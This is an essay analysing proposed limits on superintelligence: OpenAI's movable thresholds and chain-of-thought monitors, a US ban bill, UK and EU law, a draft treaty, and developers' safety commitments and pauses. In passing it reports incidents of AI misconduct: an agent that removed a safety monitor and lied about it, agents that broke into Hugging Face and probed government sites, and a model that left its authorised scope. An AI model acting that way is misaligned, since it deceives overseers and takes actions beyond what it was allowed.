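Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it, and eventually on a series of further limits. His example of such a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to get worse as the models improve. He also thinks that AI could help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that its help with safety research is unlikely to keep pace.

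Altman and Brockman turned this into company policy eight days later. OpenAI's post proposes limits on superintelligence relative to people, which may rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It also says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarizes the reason for the limits as the risk that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it with other evaluations to set the thresholds.

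The first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing and notice when it misbehaves. This is a sensible place to start because most other safeguards rely on somebody noticing misbehavior. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A usable test might have colleagues plant sabotage in an agent's work and require the monitor to catch, say, 99 cases in 100. OpenAI has not published such a requirement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki's essay does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would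 verify it. The later post does not specify these either, and Constantin notes that it also does not say where the first limit should be.

Setting limits "relative to people" is difficult because the thresholds are in log-perplexity, and a value of 0.76 has no obvious human equivalent. Human ability is also hard to define once people work with AI. If the comparison includes what a researcher can do with an AI assistant, then a better assistant raises human ability, which raises the limit, which permits a better assistant. A limit relative to unaided people would avoid this circularity, but it would hardly ever rise.

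OpenAI argues that developers need common rules because cautious companies otherwise fall behind. It says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". By publishing its scores, it has at least given competitors something valuable, and Microsoft has done the same. thezvi urges Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too, though he suspects securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until mid-December because it only recently sold shares to the public.

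### Who decides that a limit may be lifted

The Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement gives no number or measure for this limit. The prohibition is conditional, although people often cite the statement as a call for a permanent ban.

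| Proposal | Who decides that the condition holds | If it never holds | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's compute caps | Governments that host AI systems | The caps stay | Stop above the cap |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Nobody yet; developers must show that safeguards suffice | Developers stay below the threshold, if they keep their word | Go, until someone sets the first limit |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody yet; scientists and the public must agree | The prohibition stays | Stop |

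Both of the Statement's conditions are hard to apply. A consensus is more than a majority, but if it requires nine in ten researchers, slightly more than a tenth of the field can keep the prohibition in place permanently. People would also have to decide who belongs to the field and whether to count researchers whose income depends on AI companies. The researchers would be agreeing on a prediction about a system nobody has built, and some of the evidence they need may come only from building something close to it. A government could hold a referendum to measure public support, but the system would affect every other country too.

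OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* argued years ago that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a process for this. In November Altman, the head of OpenAI, again left it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He and supporters of a prohibition therefore agree, at least nominally, that the public should make the final decision, but neither side has an institution through which the public could make it.

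Until such an institution exists, the default matters more than the wording of the conditions. Evidence about whether people can control a new kind of AI will probably be mixed for years. Mixed evidence leaves the default in place, whether that is a prohibition that ends only with proof of safety or development that stops only with proof of danger. OpenAI's second principle takes the cautious option by putting the burden of proof on the developer at each threshold, but it has no effect where nobody has set a threshold.

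If the condition never holds, superintelligence stays forbidden under the Statement. Aguirre accepts that outcome, writing that people should not build such systems now and perhaps never should. Under Pachocki's wording, developers that never found a way to monitor their models would have to remain below the first limit forever. Altman and Brockman's remark that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control is consistent with that. Keeping the commitment would be expensive, however, and the developers that made it could agree to replace the milestone with an easier one.

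### Whether a movable limit is a limit

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, dismissed OpenAI's post the next day as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". A limit does not constrain developers if they can raise it whenever they are about to reach it.

Altman has not answered Downes, but his message on X introducing the post bears on Downes's point. He wrote that the limits can rise only as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow, and that society will have to decide how far they go. He described this as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of an adjustable cap gives some theoretical support for limits that change, though it assumes a disinterested regulator with perfect enforcement. The drift calculation also shows that a limit can shift even when its number stays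 the same.

Downes is right that the current proposal cannot stop a training run, because its limit has no first value. His objection doesn't rule out movable limits in general. A driving test has conditions for passing, and it keeps people off the road because the examiner gains nothing by passing them. To work the same way, a movable limit on AI would need a starting value, a pass mark fixed before anyone sees the results, and a judge who doesn't benefit from the outcome.

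Regulators would also need to be able to lower the capability limit, though Altman writes only of raising it. When researchers discovered how much more a model could do with chain-of-thought reasoning, a perplexity score that had seemed safe became riskier, and a regulator that could only relax its limits would have been unable to respond.

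## Laws and treaties that bind later governments

No one outside the industry judges whether OpenAI keeps to its evolving limits, and OpenAI faces no penalty for crossing them. A law could provide an outside judge and penalties, but it lasts only until the people with the power to change it do so. It binds later governments more firmly when more people must agree to undo it and when undoing it takes longer.

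### Who can undo a legal limit

In Britain, a simple majority in Parliament can repeal any act within days. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 made early elections difficult by requiring, in most cases, two-thirds of the House of Commons to vote for one. On 28 October 2019, the government asked for an election and fell short of two-thirds. The next day, the Commons passed a short bill to set an election date. The bill needed only a simple majority, and it became law on 31 October.

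Repealing a US federal statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's approval, or two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes the repeal. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. So 41 senators can usually protect an existing law, and if the president also opposes repeal, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough. A ban on superintelligence would be hard to repeal for the same reasons it is hard to pass. But opponents have easier options than repeal. Congress can refuse to fund enforcement, and a president can decline to prosecute or can pardon offenders.

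Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. Two-thirds of each chamber can pass most amendments to Germany's Basic Law, but Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. The only legal way around this is Article 146, under which the Basic Law lapses once the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to keep the protected principles. The eternity clause would not automatically protect a ban on superintelligence added to the Basic Law. A later two-thirds majority could remove the ban unless the Constitutional Court decided that human dignity required it.

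A treaty may be easier to escape than a statute. A member can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. The United States could therefore bind itself more firmly by putting the same limit in both a treaty and a statute, since the statute would stay in force after a president left the treaty.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | Time needed once they agree |
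|---|---|---|
| British act | A majority in Parliament | Days |
| US federal statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Days or weeks |
| US constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 states | Under ten months for the repeal of Prohibition in 1933 |
| German Basic Law, most provisions | Two-thirds of both chambers | Weeks |
| German Basic Law, principles under Article 79(3) | Nobody by amendment; the people, through a new constitution | No precedent |
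| Treaty with a withdrawal clause | Any member, for itself | The notice period, often three to twelve months |

The entries in the last column are almost all short. These arrangements mainly make it harder to build enough support for a change, and they give little protection once that support exists.

### Whether one legislature may bind the next

Congress could try to give an ordinary statute extra protection, for example with a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it. The traditional view is that such clauses have no effect. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court accepted that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of its successors, but it also held that a later legislature may not take back rights people have already acquired under a contract.

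In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that the traditional rule against binding later legislatures has no good basis in the US Constitution or in democratic theory. Legislatures already constrain their successors when they borrow money, sign long contracts or pay for something that nobody can undo, so Posner and Vermeule saw no reason to forbid a clause that does so openly. They considered entrenchment one more policy tool, which a legislature may use well or badly.

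John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the Constitution sets out how Congress makes law, and that a statute can't change that procedure for later Congresses. They also objected that a temporary majority could use entrenchment to escape the next election. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a middle position in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They argued that a rule should be as hard to adopt as it is to repeal, so a bare majority should never be able to pass a law that its successors need a two-thirds vote to repeal.

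Posner and Vermeule's argument applies quite well to AI, because a ban that investors expect to last discourages them from funding work toward the forbidden system. But a Congress friendly to AI companies could also use a bare majority to entrench a promise never to regulate them. The symmetric rule guards against this, but it makes an entrenched ban about as hard to get through Congress as a constitutional amendment. In any case, sponsors of an AI ban cannot count on American courts to enforce a two-thirds clause.

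Contracts can partly bind later governments, and do so more reliably. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting rules to investors who took over failing savings banks, and Congress then changed the rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court let the new law stand but held the government liable for damages. A government could similarly sign contracts with the owners of large data centres, paying them not to do banned AI training for 20 years. A later Congress could still lift the ban, but it would have to keep paying the owners or compensate them.

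### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the American bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence in their bill before introducing it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This could have included human-level systems and, on a strict reading, some models already on sale. Their later statement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions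 also cover AI that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, regardless of its other abilities.

The bill supplements its definition of superintelligence with restrictions on systems that could help create it. Casar says the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or developing new AI in place of humans. These precursor provisions may matter more than the ban itself, because inspectors can test for precursors while people are still in control, but would probably detect a superintelligent system too late. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could do only if the superintelligence didn't prevent it.

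The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 needed. The bill counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose) a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Taken literally, this would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year and could lower it as training gets cheaper, to counter drift, but a successor with other views could raise it.

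The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The bill sets no end date, so the length of the pause would depend on people who might not share the sponsors' aims. A president who wanted to end it quickly could fill the posts within months and approve weak rules. A Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders could keep advanced AI on hold for years, possibly for longer than the bill's permanent provisions lasted.

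Under the bill, individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, Tom's Guide reports, and the bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk. The threat of losing the company's entire value should outweigh most commercial reasons to break the rules. It would do little to deter a developer that expected to become too powerful to punish, which is another reason to enforce the rules on precursors first.

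The ban is "permanent" only in that it has no expiry date. As Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a new act could reverse it. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Congress could end either the ban or the moratorium by passing an act, so the two differ in what they lead investors and later politicians to expect. Even some supporters of the ban seem to think of it as provisional. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke for himself, told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times carried, that it would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

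Both bills are still in committee and will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", which means reintroducing them in January. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. This improves the bills' prospects, but they would still need Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump told the UN in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Landes notes that about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions, but voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the election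 is not good evidence that they want a ban.

### Britain and the European Union

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill on 8 September, before Sanders had formally introduced his. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition depends on this ability rather than on intelligence, so a brilliant system that could not undermine the state would be legal, while a narrow hacking system that could disable the police might not be. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, and judges would not have to compare an AI's intelligence with a human's. But the definition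 is no easier to check in advance, so this bill also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", which are resources that could contribute materially to superintelligence.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but his government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to get much further, since bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. If it did pass, the next Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority.

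Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act already bans certain uses of AI, but it does not stop a company from building a more capable model, or even a superintelligent one. It forbids, for example, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

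These prohibitions have no expiry date either, and they are harder to repeal than a British act. The European Commission must propose any change, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments must then accept it. The Commission reviews the list every year. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

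The same amendment postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, less than a week before they were due to apply. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards they needed were not ready. It is hard to say how much of the decision was due to lost resolve and how much to learning. Either way, the EU changed a date it had set in 2024, and took only about eight months to go from proposal to law. A limit that will start to apply in several years therefore deserves less trust than one already in force.

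### A draft treaty

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to continue. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Miotti argues that superintelligence built in any country would threaten every other, so a US ban must come with a policy of preventing it everywhere. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed attempt to write such a policy.

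The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that, it presumes that anyone who does unauthorised AI development beyond the agreement's limits is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual intent. Inspectors then only have to prove that someone exceeded a measurable limit.

All training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. That limit is a tenth of the American bill's threshold and a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that much compute. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites would have 16 H100 chips. At top speed, it would pass 10²² FLOP in about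 a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years, though real training runs might take twice as long. Inspectors would therefore have to trust the owners of small clusters to report such runs, or find out some other way.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the If Anyone Builds It website, includes more of the procedure. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them to declared sites that inspectors could reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Developers would hand over their training code before a monitored run and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the inspectors did not respond within 30 days, but they could extend that deadline.

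Both versions also restrict research, including the design of more efficient chips, but research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

The two versions differ most in who makes decisions. The companion version has a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority vote. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, which can act only if both agree. This is more realistic about power, but it lets either country block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because such inspections need the council's consensus. To compensate, each country would run its own intelligence effort, with access to everything the inspectors collect, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Changes to the training limits would also need both countries' consent after a 30-day emergency period. If research continued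 in secret and training became more efficient, either country could veto a tighter limit, and the existing one would restrict less and less.

The agreement is a conditional prohibition, although its designers expect it to last for decades. They suggest that governments might lift it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project can proceed carefully. They want governments to plan for a halt of decades, which would be easy to shorten, because a five-year halt might end before researchers had solved the problem.

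A country would gain very little by leaving. Only members may own or run AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence, and members would deny such chips to everyone else. The draft also authorises what it calls protective actions against any state that is building superintelligence or about to, including states that never joined. These begin with sanctions and could escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres, and members promise not to retaliate. A country that withdraws from most arms-control treaties is freed from their limits, but one that left this agreement would lose its chips and remain a possible target. This makes the agreement much harder to leave than its withdrawal terms alone could, provided that its strongest members stay in and are willing to use force. Nobody could expel or bomb the United States or China without unacceptable consequences, so these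 penalties work mainly against weaker states.

### When cheating pays

The two strongest members have to decide for themselves that cheating isn't worth it. Suppose complying is worth 0, cheating gains G if nobody detects it, and the cheater loses C if somebody does. With a probability of detection p, cheating is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × C

and it pays whenever p is below G / (G + C). If the gain is 5 and the cost of getting caught is 20, cheating pays only when the chance of detection is below 5/25, or 20%. Moderately good inspections would deter it.

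If the prize is 100 and the loss from getting caught is still 20, a government will comply only if the chance of detection is above 100/120, or about 83%. A government that believes superintelligence will determine who dominates the world could easily value the prize this highly or higher. Heavier sanctions would help, but the loss from getting caught would have to rise from 20 to 400 to bring the threshold back down to 20%.

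Secret projects are easier to catch if they take longer. The 83% chance of detection applies to the whole project, so if inspectors have an independent chance of catching it each year, that chance must be 45% for a three-year project but only 16% for a ten-year one. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, which means that inspectors need a much higher chance of catching a cheater each year.

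A government is harder to deter from cheating if it fears that its rival is cheating. Suppose it expects to lose 50 if it complies while its rival secretly builds the system, and believes that building its own would prevent this loss. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is cheating, complying is worth −10 instead of 0, and it will cheat unless detection is at least 92% likely. If it thinks the chance is above 40%, it will build the system even if it is certain to get caught. Inspections must therefore deter cheating and also reassure governments that their rivals are complying, which is hard if either side can block them.

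Scher and colleagues reasonably reply that the incentive to cheat is "illusory" because a race to superintelligence has no winners. If nobody can control the system, whoever builds it first faces a catastrophe. Suppose a cheater gains 100 if it keeps control of its system and loses 1,000 if it doesn't, and the chance of losing control is 10%. The expected value of cheating is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so cheating is a bad idea even if nobody ever finds out. With these payoffs, cheating has a negative expected value whenever the chance of losing control exceeds about 9%.

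How much this helps depends on what each government believes. One that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% still values the prize at 89, and the chance of detection must be above 82% to deter it, hardly less than before. The most optimistic government is the most likely to cheat, so persuading the average leader is not enough. The reply is also weaker when a government expects its rival to build the same system anyway, because it then faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it complies.

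Some violations would stop well short of superintelligence. A government might secretly train a model at 10²⁵ FLOP to get better cyberweapons, with little fear of losing control of it. Ordinary inspections might deter this, because the gain is closer to 5 than to 100, but arguing that the prize is worthless would not.

On balance, an early agreement is better. Evidence that people cannot control advanced AI would reduce what every government expects to gain from building it first, and convincing the most optimistic government may improve compliance more than raising the chance of detecting violations by a few percentage points. But if that evidence arrives only when one country is a few months from building advanced AI, that country will have little time to be convinced and strong reasons to dismiss the evidence.

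### Red lines and the diplomacy of 2026

In September 2025, at the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to set up ways to enforce the agreement. They suggested, for example, keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that copy themselves without human permission. Governments have not reached such an agreement, and they are now working towards dates after the deadline.

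The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). Rein Tammsaar, one of its chairs, called the risks "very real" but said governments should not stop innovation. The next dialogue is due in May 2027 (RTTNews, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*, 2026). In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, took up the idea of red lines and called for common safety limits with independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

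The closest governments have come to an answer is A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. It asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call is not binding and names no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Even if governments created the institution as described, states would meet when AI crossed a threshold but would not necessarily halt its development.

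The next day, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI in his speech to the General Assembly. On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That moves the target to late 2027, and a framework for managing risks could be much weaker than a list of prohibitions. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, which gives it a forum that includes the United States and China.

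After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither limits what anyone may build, but both resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues recommend, in which rivals exchange information and build confidence before they accept inspections or give anything up.

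## Developers' promises to limit themselves

Many of the limits on advanced AI are promises that developers have made about their own conduct. Each promise has a trigger, the event that brings it into force, and an action that the developer promises to take. Someone has to judge whether the trigger has occurred, and someone may be able to waive the promise. A developer that breaks it may or may not face consequences.

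A restaurant might promise to close its kitchen if anyone finds rats. Customers can rely on this promise if a health inspector checks for rats and can revoke the restaurant's licence. They have much less reason to rely on it if the owner does the checking, decides how many rats are enough to close the kitchen, and can rewrite the promise overnight.

### If-then commitments

Most developers' safety policies take the form of if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and promises to delay release or even development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

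Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. His trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause earlier, when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

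The ideal test would be to give amateurs the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless substitutes or ask questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably some way from the tripwire.

Karnofsky expects conditional commitments to appeal both to people who think the triggering capability is imminent and to people who think it may never come, since the second group expects to pay for little more than tests. He is probably right, but this broad appeal is also a weakness. A developer that signs because the trigger looks remote hasn't shown that it will accept the limits once they apply, which is the problem of time inconsistency again.

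By mid-2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published such policies, and 16 companies had said they would write one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies tied each level of danger to particular safeguards, while Google DeepMind's let the company choose safeguards case by case.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outruns its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.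 Anthropic itself judged whether that had happened, and it could revise the policy. Breaking the policy would mainly have damaged the company's reputation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. The policy now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with rules for outside review. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays a TIME article, the company also now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

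Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

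The argument against pausing alone has some merit, but a conditional promise can avoid the problem. Suppose two developers each get 6 if both pause and 3 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. If one developer promises to pause whatever happens, its rival does better by carrying on, because it gets 8 instead of 6. If the developer promises to pause only for as long as its rival does, the rival can get 6 by pausing or 3 by carrying on, so it pauses.

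Anthropic's reasoning supports replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one. A promise to match competitors' safety efforts is a weaker kind of conditional promise, because if every competitor cuts its safeguards, Anthropic can cut its own and still keep its word.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy because it lost resolve or because it learned something. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also written in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The revision counts partly as learning, since the company had named in advance the evidence that would change its mind.

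But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, and that he should hold the company to it. The post's author concedes that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Both accounts can be true, because the written promise included a way out but some employees seem to have described it as if there were none.

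In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the old policy with real effects. Anthropic built and applied the safeguards for its third safety level, OpenAI and DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into law. He also says Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He reads version 3.0 as replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic.

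The change soon mattered, because in the autumn Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A policy like the one from 2023 would have required particular safeguards at such a threshold, and a pause if they weren't ready.

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications that it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge applied immediately and had no expiry date, but Google removed the list in February 2025, less than seven years later. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should win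 it. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

Both companies pointed to competition. Competition is the easiest pressure on a developer to foresee, so a promise that doesn't provide for it is badly designed.

### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well companies keep their promises. Sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments that the White House first negotiated in 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric based on these commitments and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

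OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These marks measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it also scores zero. A low score therefore means that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise, which is a problem if damage to its reputation is the only penalty for breaking it. The scores are also a poor guide to promises about stopping, because none of the eight commitments required a company to give up a model it wanted to build.

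### Pauses that did happen

Better evidence of restraint comes from 2026, when two developers stopped work that they had planned to do.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did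 not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, but outsiders can't easily measure by how much. Both pauses followed containment failures, and OpenAI decided when they would begin and what would end them. They are good evidence that a leading developer can stop after an accident, while the public is watching. It is harder for a company to stop because of an earlier promise, when nothing has gone wrong yet and a profitable launch is in view.

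Anthropic's delay comes closer to meeting that test. Amodei put off pretraining the next model by at least six weeks to protect its weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

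Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The staff transfers are probably a better sign of intent than the dates, since they take people away from building more capable models.

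Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best outside evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, which listed as a business risk that the company had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic did move something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

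Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### What a waiting period buys

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer.

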